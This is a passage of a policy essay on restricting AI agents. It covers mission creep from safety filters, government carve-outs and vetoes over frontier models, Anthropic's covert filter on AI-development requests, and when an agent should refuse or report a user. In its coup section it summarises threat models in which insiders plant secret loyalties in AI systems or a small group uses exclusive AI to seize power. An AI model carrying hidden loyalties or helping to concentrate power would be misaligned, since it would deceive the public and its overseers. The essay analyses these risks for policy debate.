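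Agreement between the United States and China is therefore essential. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by members of a long-running dialogue between experts from the two countries, explores whether the United States and China could coordinate against misuse by non-state groups. Both governments have reason to fear a terrorist with a pathogen. But each would have to trust the other not to keep the banned models for itself, which a ban would not prevent.

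The United States doesn't restrict its own open models much either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly leave these models out. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, which used the open model GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents. He argues in the article that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of such releases, calls that overstated. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

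Zuckerberg adds that blocking foreign open models would leave people with worse AI and centralize power. This is a strong objection to banning all capable models, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers only biology and lets developers release the weights after filtering out the dangerous material, because users would keep nearly everything else. Such a rule would still work only if governments agreed on a test and filtering worked in the largest models.

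The last resort is to control computing hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could license large purchases, record where the chips go and inspect data centres. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that the controls were somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent, but far more people have ordinary uses for them than for enriched uranium.

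Chip controls have slowed developers but not stopped them. Zuckerberg considers American export controls a success, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after the closed model it matched. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power a given ability requires, so a fixed limit on chips would gradually stop working. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so limits on training can't stop people from running models whose weights are already public.

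An emergency cut in computing power, like the one Buterin proposed, avoids some of these problems because it only has to last a year or two. It would lengthen the adaptation period but greatly harm everyone who relies on AI. Permanent limits would have to tighten every year until they covered home graphics cards. Inspectors would then need to know what private computers were running, and whoever directed the inspectors could shut down anyone's agent.

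## How restrictions meant for catastrophes spread to politics and commerce

Inspectors who can search private computers for work on pathogens can also search them for pirated films or banned pamphlets. Mission creep is the gradual expansion of a restriction or power beyond the purpose that justified it. Premise 5, that whoever restricts agents gains the power that wide access was supposed to deny them, is much more worrying if narrow restrictions tend to expand in this way.

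### How one step makes the next easier

The American law professor Eugene Volokh explains how this happens in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you like makes it materially more likely that other people will make a decision you oppose. He thinks we should ask whether other voters, judges and legislators will choose to draw a line between the two decisions, not only whether a clear line is possible.

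One of Volokh's examples is street cameras. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want simple cameras, and 60 percent want cameras with face recognition and permanent recordings. Suppose 30 percent of the people who like cameras would vote against them because of the cost. A proposal for the full system gets only 42 percent of the vote and fails. Simple cameras get 56 percent, which Volokh assumes is enough to pass. Once the cameras are up, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60 percent. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the people who wanted only simple cameras have helped bring about the result they most opposed.

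The costs of an AI filter similarly come mostly at the start. A company's first weapons classifier requires computing power, engineers, and staff to handle complaints. Covering another subject mostly requires new rules and more training examples. Anthropic described the classifiers it launched with Fable 5 as an extension of its earlier ones.

Efforts to enforce a restriction can also expand it. If people get around a filter by using private mode or an open-weight model, the next proposal may be to scan private conversations or inspect home computers. Some people who opposed the filter might support that because they dislike a rule that doesn't work, just as some people who would rather keep marijuana legal may still prefer a strict ban to one that everyone ignores.

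Small changes attract little opposition. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, by Volokh, describes a 1993 debate in Princeton about minors' access to cigarette machines, in which a health official said there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The health commission later banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. Many people would welcome that outcome, but the official's assurance was wrong. Similarly, if an AI company added twenty filters that each affected 0.03 percent of requests, hardly anyone would have a strong reason to fight any one of them, though together they could affect up to 0.6 percent of requests.

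Restrictions can also change attitudes. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that people often assume the reasons for a rule are sound because the rule exists, so the effect depends on what they think those reasons are. People have little reason to accept filters on other subjects if they think a weapons filter exists because nobody should help with mass murder. But if they think it exists because companies should keep harmful information from the public, they may also accept filters on drugs, extremist politics or unorthodox medical advice.

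Finally, officials and judges can cite the first restriction as a precedent, which makes later ones easier to defend. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the June 2026 order against the two models an escalation in the use of export controls.

### Searches justified by terrorism and used for drugs

Volokh made up the numbers in his examples, so they show that creep is possible but not how common it is. One of the best-documented cases of creep is the American delayed-notice search ("sneak and peek"). Police normally have to tell people when they search their property. The USA PATRIOT Act, signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let them search in secret with a judge's approval and tell the person later.

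The early figures below come from Reason's *'Sneak and Peek' Warrants Intended for Terrorism Mostly Used in Drug Cases* and Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing*. The later ones come from the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) and U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

| Period | Delayed-notice searches or requests | Purpose |
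|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to April 2003 | 47 searches | Not broken down |
| Fiscal 2010 | 3,970 requests | Mostly drugs |
| Fiscal 2013 | 11,129 requests | 51 concerned terrorism |
| Fiscal 2020 | Close to 20,000 warrants and over 10,000 extensions | Over 70% of warrants for drugs; fewer than 250 terrorism investigations |
| Fiscal 2023 | 16,987 requests for warrants and 9,328 for extensions | 72% of warrants for drugs, 6% for fraud, 5% for weapons |

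Judges denied only 73 of the 16,987 requests for warrants in 2023, or about one in 230. Congress has required annual public reports since fiscal 2007, but publishing the figures didn't stop police from using the power mainly in drug cases. The number of warrants has fallen somewhat since 2020, while the share for drug cases has hardly changed.

This is a less clear case of mission creep than critics suggest. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the law covered evidence of any federal crime from the start, and before 2001 appeals courts had already ruled on secret searches of suspected methamphetamine laboratories. Fear of terrorism helped pass a power that police also wanted for ordinary crime, and its use grew enormously without anyone having to change the law's purpose. If legislators responded to a biological attack by letting officials restrict "dangerous AI output", officials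 could likewise apply the law to other things without an amendment.

### A child-abuse filter reused for copyright

Britain's Cleanfeed is a clearer example. BT, the country's largest internet provider, launched it in 2004 to block websites that the Internet Watch Foundation had identified as showing child sexual abuse. McIntyre (2011), in *Newzbin2*, recalls that people were already worried that copyright holders would want to use the system. A BT director replied that the company would cancel the project if pressure to extend it grew too great.

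In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a website that helped its members find pirated films. They wanted BT to use the measures it already used against child abuse sites, including one that inspects internet traffic to block particular web addresses, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2011). The judge agreed, reasoning that the order "merely requires BT to implement an existing technical solution" and that BT had not complained of excessive cost. A film industry representative said the studios had chosen BT because it was the largest provider and already had the technology.

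BT's promise to cancel Cleanfeed had little effect. In 2014 the High Court went further and ordered internet providers to block websites that sold counterfeit luxury goods. In ten years, a technique that BT had adopted against child abuse had spread to copyright and then to trademarks. The Internet Watch Foundation kept to its narrow job, and its blocking list remained limited to child sexual abuse, but nothing similar limited what a court could order BT to do with its equipment.

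An AI provider might promise to remove its weapons filter if a government tried to use it for censorship. That promise would be even harder to keep than BT's, because removing the filter would also remove the protection against weapons. A court could also point out that the provider already knew how to block a subject.

### Safety filters and rival developers

Anthropic's filters have already spread beyond weapons. According to its launch post for Fable 5, the company's classifiers had long blocked only "a narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries". In June 2026 Anthropic widened that filter to most requests about biology and chemistry, because it feared that well-resourced attackers would seek help with very risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work.

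Fable also had filters for hacking and for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The launch post listed these subjects, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the system card described one more filter, for work on building leading AI models, such as designing specialized chips or the systems that train models across many computers.

At first, Fable still answered users affected by this filter, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse without telling them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers were furious, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Anthropic apologized the day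 after the launch and made the filter visible, but it kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, argues that the company should have dropped it.

Anthropic's stated reason is that it might otherwise help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. This safety concern is real, but it overlaps with a commercial one. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of the system card. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the same kind of research. If the danger is faster progress, a rule that exempts a leading company is poorly suited to preventing it.

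A company may reasonably decline to help its rivals, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, defends Anthropic's reasons for doing so as fully legitimate. The problem is presenting that decision as protection against mass deaths. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* introduces the filters by warning of bioweapons and large-scale cyberattacks, but its list of blocked subjects also includes distillation and "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks". The documents prove that Anthropic extended its filters to a commercially important subject, though not that commerce was the main motive.

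The safety argument for restricting distillation is stronger. Anthropic fears that rivals could use it to copy much of a model's ability and release it without safeguards. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, copying could leave people even less time to prepare. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg objects to treating distillation as harmful because he thinks people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. Each company's position also suits its business. Meta, for example, wants to release open models and would benefit from the freedom to distill.

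The biology filter later became narrower, which shows that the spread of restrictions can be reversed. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to listen to complaints from doctors and biologists, who are customers it wants to keep. It has much less reason to help a competitor.

### Rules that were political from the start

Governments also regulate what models may say about politics, and the clearest examples did not begin as rules about weapons. China's 2023 measures require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and show that it refuses at least 95 percent of those they test. They also need a bank of questions that the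 model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of these.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from four AI companies and accused them of deceptive business practices because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

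The American order is far narrower than the Chinese rules. It covers only what the federal government buys, and companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to give all its customers the model that complies than to maintain two.

The purpose was political from the start, so none of this counts as mission creep. A government that wants political control doesn't need a weapons filter as an excuse, but it could still make use of one, since the company would already have the staff and software to test what a model refuses.

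### Limits that stayed narrow

Some restrictions have lasted for decades without spreading in this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons but lets industry make them for peaceful purposes. An international organization in The Hague inspects chemical plants. In 2019, after attackers had used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, the treaty's members added Novichoks to its list of the most dangerous chemicals, an expansion that stayed within the treaty's original purpose.

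American prosecutors did try to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention beyond its purpose. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the law implementing the treaty, and she received six years in prison. In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in her favour because it did not believe Congress had meant a chemical weapons law to cover a domestic quarrel.

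American gun law contains another example. Since 1934, federal law has defined a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed dozens of people using rifles with bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The government responded by classifying bump stocks as machine guns. The Supreme Court struck that rule down in 2024 because the trigger still moves for every shot.

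The same court had ruled in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) that people have a right to keep handguns at home, but governments may ban "dangerous and unusual weapons". Volokh's original article used gun registration leading to confiscation as its main example of a slippery slope. In *An Introduction to Thinking About Slippery Slope Arguments*, he notes that *Heller* has since made confiscation unconstitutional, though the decision was only five to four, so a later court could overrule it.

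Whether an ability is "unusual" would be a poor test for restricting AI, because the restriction itself can keep the ability unusual. A weapon that a government bans early never becomes common. Likewise, if a company withheld an AI ability from the public on the day it appeared, the test would justify withholding it forever.

### What kept them narrow

| Restriction | What it covers | Who applies it | Expiry date | Result |
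|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed-notice searches | Evidence of any federal crime | Police, with a judge's approval | None | Mostly drug cases |
| Cleanfeed | A list of child abuse sites | A separate foundation writes the list; BT runs the equipment | None | The list stayed narrow, but courts extended the blocking |
| Fable's filters | Subjects that Anthropic chooses | Anthropic | None | Spread to rivals' AI development |
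| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals used as weapons | International inspectors and national courts | None | Stayed narrow |
| Machine-gun law | More than one shot per function of the trigger | A federal agency and the courts | None | The court rejected an extension to bump stocks |

A precise definition seems to help most to keep a restriction from spreading. Anyone can take a rifle apart and see how its trigger works, but the person in charge decides what counts as "dangerous information". Precise definitions also leave gaps. The definition that stopped officials from extending the machine-gun law left bump stocks legal under it, and a filter that covered only listed pathogens would miss a dangerous organism that nobody had listed.

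False claims of harm are easier to expose when harm is defined in physical terms. Even a narrow prohibition can serve as a pretext, as when the United States and Britain justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by saying that it had weapons of mass destruction. But because that claim was about physical objects, searchers could later establish that Iraq had no stockpiles. No similar search could disprove a claim that a country's chatbots spread harmful ideas.

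Courts are not always reliable protection. Judges approved nearly all the delayed-notice searches, and a judge ordered BT to extend Cleanfeed beyond child abuse material. Bond could argue her case, but a judge who approves a secret search hears only from the government. BT got a hearing too, but no rule limited its blocking equipment to its original use. Courts are therefore most useful when the people affected can take part and cite a legal limit, and someone whose agent refuses a request can usually do neither.

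Separate operators helped with both Cleanfeed's list and the chemical weapons treaty, though a narrow list doesn't stop someone from loading another into the same system. None of the lasting limits in the table had an expiry date. Expiry dates are more useful for broad emergency powers, because they force a new decision. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a part of the PATRIOT Act that needed regular renewal. Congress renewed it several times, then ended the bulk collection in 2015 after Edward Snowden exposed it. Congress had exempted delayed-notice searches from the act's expiry dates, and that power continues.

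### When fear of creep blocks a useful rule

People can oppose almost any restriction by imagining what it might lead to. Volokh takes slippery slopes seriously but accepts that societies need some searches and some limits on speech, and that a first step is often a risk worth taking. He calls it "slippery slope inefficiency" when most people think a rule is good but it fails because enough of them fear the next one.

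The case for a weapons filter depends partly on how likely it is to lead to political censorship. Suppose the chance is one in ten. If nothing else were at stake, rejecting the filter would make sense only if the censorship would do more than ten times as much harm as the filter is expected to prevent. If a law cut the chance to one in a hundred, the censorship would have to do more than a hundred times as much harm. Both people who worry about restrictions spreading and people who want the filter therefore have good reason to support such a law.

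Volokh argues that a constitutional right to own some guns can make gun owners more willing to accept modest controls, because they no longer expect confiscation to follow. Similarly, people could be more willing to accept a weapons filter on AI if the law barred the government from ordering AI companies to filter political views. American free-speech law may already provide part of that protection, but courts have not settled how far it covers what a model writes.

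Doing nothing can also lead to broad restrictions. The secret search power came from a law Congress passed within weeks of an attack, when few legislators wanted to argue about its scope. If someone used an agent to kill thousands of people, governments would probably act just as quickly, with little time to write a precise definition.

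## Who keeps the capability when the public is refused it

Rules that keep something dangerous from the public nearly always let somebody else have it. Police carry weapons that civilians can't buy, and army laboratories keep anthrax. A rule that withholds a dangerous capability from the public but lets named bodies use it is a carve-out. With AI, those bodies are usually government agencies, the developer, and firms that either of them has chosen. They gain an advantage over everyone else even if the rule stays narrow and the people who wrote it only want to prevent mass deaths.

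### How withholding a capability creates power

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws gives a way to calculate the size of such an advantage. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an intelligence agency and the program's users can each independently find 50 of them with the best AI. The agency can then exploit the 25 flaws that it has found and the users have missed. If a safety rule leaves the users with weaker AI, so that they find only 10, the agency can exploit 45, nearly twice as many, even though its own AI has not improved.

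A software company with access to the withheld AI could close this gap by fixing the program for everyone, as members of Project Glasswing do. The agency could also report the flaws it finds, but agencies sometimes prefer to keep them secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 others used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

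How much power a carve-out creates depends on which capability it withholds from the public. A government that alone could get AI help with virology would gain a weapon against other countries but little day-to-day control over its own people, because a plague would kill its supporters too. Hacking is far more useful for control, since an agency can read one journalist's messages without affecting anyone else. The ability to build better AI gives even more power because it leads to all the other capabilities. Carve-outs for hacking and AI development therefore deserve much more suspicion than carve-outs for biology.

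### The nuclear bargain

The best-known exemption is in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because each had tested one before 1967. The other members agree never to acquire them and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five commit to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament.

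The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have worked well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine do today. The treaty has worked less well at disarming the five countries it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five countries still have arsenals, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian ones expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally due to run for 25 years. When its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their chance to let it lapse if the five didn't disarm.

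An AI carve-out offers the public a worse bargain than the nuclear treaty offers countries. Countries negotiated the treaty, and any of them can leave with three months' notice. People who use AI negotiate nothing and get no promise that agencies will ever give up the capability. Inspection is lopsided in both cases. The five nuclear powers choose which of their plants to open to inspectors, and Anthropic keeps ordinary users' records for 30 days while exempting some large organizations. Officials can also use AI to read a citizen's email or win a lawsuit, which they can't do with a nuclear weapon.

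But with AI, the period of exclusive access can be much shorter. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough. Such a delay gives the organizations chosen for access a temporary lead, which matters far less than a permanent one unless they can use it to entrench themselves.

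### Who gained access and who gained a veto

Governments and companies agreed, proposed or fought over several arrangements of this kind in 2025 and 2026:

| Arrangement | Who gains access | Who gains or holds a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Government versions of commercial models | Agencies that do classified work | The developer, through limits in its contracts |
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies, up to 30 days before release | Nobody, formally |
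| US export-control order, 12 June 2026 | Chosen American institutions, which got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5 | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the Pentagon and the NSA |
| Zuckerberg's proposal | The government, while a model is still in training | Nobody new |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Auditors, who see how a company controls its models | Nobody outside the company, by law |
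| EU AI Act powers, from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, to evaluate models | The Commission, over sales in the EU |
| The US defence department's demand to Anthropic | The department, for all lawful uses | Anthropic would have lost its veto over two uses |

The government versions came first. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. The next month the defence department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Fewer refusals are reasonable for an analyst who works with secrets, but the public can't learn how the government's model behaves by testing the public version.

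The executive order of June 2026 added early access for the government. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency must design a classified test of hacking ability and set the score at which a model is covered. Developers can then give the government access before release, potentially for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the law firm Alston & Bird stresses that the order disclaims any power to require licences for AI models.

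Ten days later the government used a different power to do much the same thing. Its export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect at once. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had offered only verbal evidence of a problem. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* calls it, after the company agreed to security commitments. GovConWire lists four of these, including expanded government access to models before release. The June order had disclaimed a veto and left early access voluntary, but the export controls acted as a veto and helped the government secure that access.

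The government cleared Mythos 5 to return first, for the chosen institutions, while the public version, Fable 5, which has more safeguards, stayed offline. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that officials were still wary of making the technology broadly available, even with those safeguards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to Fable 5's return, which other agencies thought was safe. The NSA had an interest in the decision because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones.

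Zuckerberg says that giving the government unfinished models would strengthen national security without "causing an imbalance of power". But he also suggests that the government might need "some period of advantage" with advanced systems, and elsewhere in the Meta essay he calls even a two-month lead in AI incredibly valuable. An intelligence agency should benefit from such a lead too. An unfinished model may also refuse very little, because developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. His proposal would work best if the government could use the early version only to find and repair flaws.

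The White House Accord, which six companies signed, gives the government less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. That leaves decisions about dangerous capabilities mostly to the developers, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding.

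The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In principle, an army could therefore keep using a system built on a model that the Commission had withdrawn from everyone else.

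The American defence department's dispute with Anthropic was about what officials may do once they have access. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the government's action.

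The department had a serious argument that elected governments, not an unelected company like Anthropic, should decide how to defend a country. But "all lawful purposes" is a loose limit when the law is out of date. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in public places. Sorting through so much material used to be hard, but AI could transcribe it and build a picture of most citizens' loyalties. The dispute also suggests that a company's limits on how officials use its AI are fragile, since the government can punish the company and buy from a competitor.

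### Using the advantage to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine the worst outcome in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed help from soldiers who will shoot and officials who will obey, and some of them refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that obstacle. The three researchers describe three dangers:

- Leaders could deploy AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law.
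- Insiders could build secret loyalties into AI systems that seem to serve everyone.
- A small group could have exclusive access to the abilities that a coup requires, such as hacking, weapons design and strategy.

A carve-out contributes most directly to exclusive access. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that access to the best AI could become very limited if its capabilities get more dangerous. It adds that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because they persuaded other forces not to intervene, so plotters might need to control only a small part of an automated army. But it also notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, that armed forces will probably be cautious about autonomous weapons, and that someone who captured one institution would still be a long way from controlling everything.

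Amodei thinks misuse to seize power is likely the greater worry. The actors he fears are, in order, the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. An American carve-out would do nothing about China's government, and it would leave the capability with the American government and American companies, both on his list. He proposes arming democracies with AI but forbidding them to use it for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. He also worries that a drone army might need too few "fingers on the button".

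Giving every citizen a capable agent would do little to stop a drone army, but it could help earlier, when outsiders might still discover a plot. A hidden loyalty may be very hard to find if the people looking for it have much weaker AI than those who planted it. This is mainly a reason to give full access to courts, legislatures and independent testers, in line with Davidson and colleagues' call for several independent groups to share the strongest capabilities. It is a much weaker reason to give everyone help with pathogens.

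### Does restriction make people less safe?

Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict controls on AI development could cause the disaster they were meant to prevent. An AI model is a general tool, like a computer, so its maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A government that demands this guarantee would have to keep the full model from the public. Those with the full model, mostly large companies and states, would become far more powerful than people who can use only the products built on it. If criminals stole the model, most defenders would have nothing comparable.

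Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025, updated 2026). They contrast nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, with resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce, concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If most services rely on a few approved models, a weakness in one can affect everyone. They favour many separate defences, so that no single breach is catastrophic.

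The evidence on hacking mostly supports the argument. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and since November anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking. A permanent ban on public access to such abilities would have failed, and a ban that kept the best AI from volunteer maintainers would have left them worse off. The argument fits biology less well. A second vaccine laboratory adds resilience, but it can't stop an outbreak that spreads before either laboratory has a vaccine.

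Howard's concern about power also applies less to a narrow filter than to a licence for the whole model. Someone who uses Fable without its help on virology still has most of what Anthropic's partners have. But governments may not limit themselves to narrow filters. In June the American government objected to help with software flaws, and the public lost access to the entire model.

### The case for fewer hands

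Some also argue that it is safer for AI that can invent new weapons and build still better AI to have few owners from the start. They reason that a rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but such an AI might give its owner a new kind of weapon every month. Defenders would have to prepare for all of them, while the most ruthless owner would gain by attacking first. They add that preventing this would require watching everyone, which would concentrate power anyway.

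Suppose each person who controls such an AI has a 1 percent chance of being someone who would use it to destroy or enslave everyone else. The chance of disaster is 1 percent with one controller, but with 100 controllers, the chance that at least one is that dangerous rises to 63 percent. To bring the risk back to 1 percent, the others would have to stop about 99 percent of the dangerous ones. In general, with n controllers, they would have to stop a share of about 1 − 1/n.

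But the calculation assumes that the sole controller is no worse than anyone else, and people who win a struggle for absolute power are unlikely to be typical. If the winner had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, the 100 controllers would only have to stop about 78 percent. A failure among many controllers may also leave survivors who can recover and learn from it, whereas nobody could correct a ruler with a perfectly loyal army.

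A more hopeful version of the argument is that most rulers would behave better if their power were secure. Past rulers often did terrible things because they feared rivals, wanted other people's wealth or believed false reports from frightened subordinates. Someone with no rivals, unlimited wealth and an honest AI adviser would have none of these reasons. This could be true, and bad information did contribute to disasters such as the famine during China's Great Leap Forward. But nobody has ever held such power, so there is no direct evidence. Stalin had defeated his main rivals by 1929, and his worst purge came eight years later. A supporter can reply that he never felt secure, but the same could be said of any tyrant, which makes the theory very hard to test.

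Before one group could become the sole controller, several governments and companies would compete for that position, and the argument for concentration itself implies that such competition brings out the worst in people. The argument therefore supports slowing the development of such AI, or sharing control of it among several institutions, more than it supports letting one group win. It hardly applies to today's agents, and someone who accepts it could still favour open-weight models for now.

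### Limits for those who keep the capability

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes letting the government block a model after an outside assessment, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, or automated research that makes these risks worse. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's statement on the June order likewise accepts a power to block unsafe models if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". These conditions would make the veto harder to abuse, but they would not stop the developer, or an agency with early access, from using a model that the public can't have.

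A rule against dangerous uses of AI could apply to everyone, including governments. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons for all its members. But nobody inspects them, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining. An equivalent rule for AI would require models to refuse even officials who want help making a pathogen more contagious, and would let outside testers check the government's version. Biodefence laboratories might need exceptions, but an exception for one named laboratory and project would be much safer than one for "national security".

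Equal limits would work badly for hacking because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Time limits and disclosure would work better. Agencies could keep a capability to themselves for a fixed period before the public gets it, and report the flaws they find to the people who can fix them. The United States already has a process for deciding which flaws to reveal, but agencies that want to exploit the flaws take part in the decision. The government could also publish the list of institutions with special access. It can't easily publish a classified test, but a few legislators or judges could see it.

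For surveillance, the obvious condition is a warrant. The EU's AI Act generally lets police use live face recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack, and only with approval from a court or another independent authority. Warrants are far from perfect, since courts rarely refuse applications for secret searches. Officials can also easily avoid needing a warrant if they can buy the information. Amodei points out that American agencies can buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he wants Congress to close this loophole before AI makes such data much more revealing.

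He also proposes that courts be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that nobody use fully autonomous weapons inside the country. An off switch would protect people only if the court's order overrode the commander's, so testers would have to check this before the armed forces bought the weapons.

His most original proposal would give anyone facing a lawsuit, a regulatory penalty or similar action by the government a right to AI at least as capable as the AI that officials use in that case. This would make Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer a legal entitlement, and it would rarely require giving anyone help with weapons. But people under secret surveillance couldn't claim the right, because they wouldn't know that the government was acting against them.

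## When a loyal agent should refuse, withdraw or report

If everyone had a superintelligent AI lawyer, a few of the clients would be planning murders. Human lawyers and therapists sometimes have clients like that too. Both professions owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, but have rules about when those duties stop. Those rules are a good starting point for deciding what an agent should do if its user seems to be preparing an attack.

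### Four possible responses

An adviser whose client plans to hurt people can refuse to help, end the relationship, warn the people in danger, or report the client to the authorities. These responses differ in who learns about the plan and in how much harm a mistake would do.

| Response | Who learns of the plan | What a mistake costs an innocent client | What a guilty client can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
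| Refuse | Nobody new | One piece of help | Ask again or ask somebody else |
| End the relationship | Nobody new | All further help | Find another adviser |
| Warn a possible victim | The victim | Embarrassment, and perhaps a friendship or a job | Attack anyway or pick another victim |
| Report to the authorities | The police or another agency | Possibly a search, an arrest or a lasting record | Little, if the authorities act in time |

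An agent can refuse without telling anyone, so refusal works on a home computer or in Meta's proposed private mode. Reporting requires some company or agency to collect, judge and store reports from everyone's agents, and that organization would learn a great deal about innocent people. People who want agents to limit central power can therefore accept refusal much more easily than reporting.

Ending the relationship with a user falls between refusing and reporting. An agent can stop a conversation by itself, but only the provider can close an account, and the provider must then recognize the person if they return under another name.

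Warnings work best when a particular person or organization is in danger. An agent might warn a hospital that the agent's user plans to attack the hospital's network. A pathogen threatens everybody, so the warning would have to go to the government, which makes it a report.

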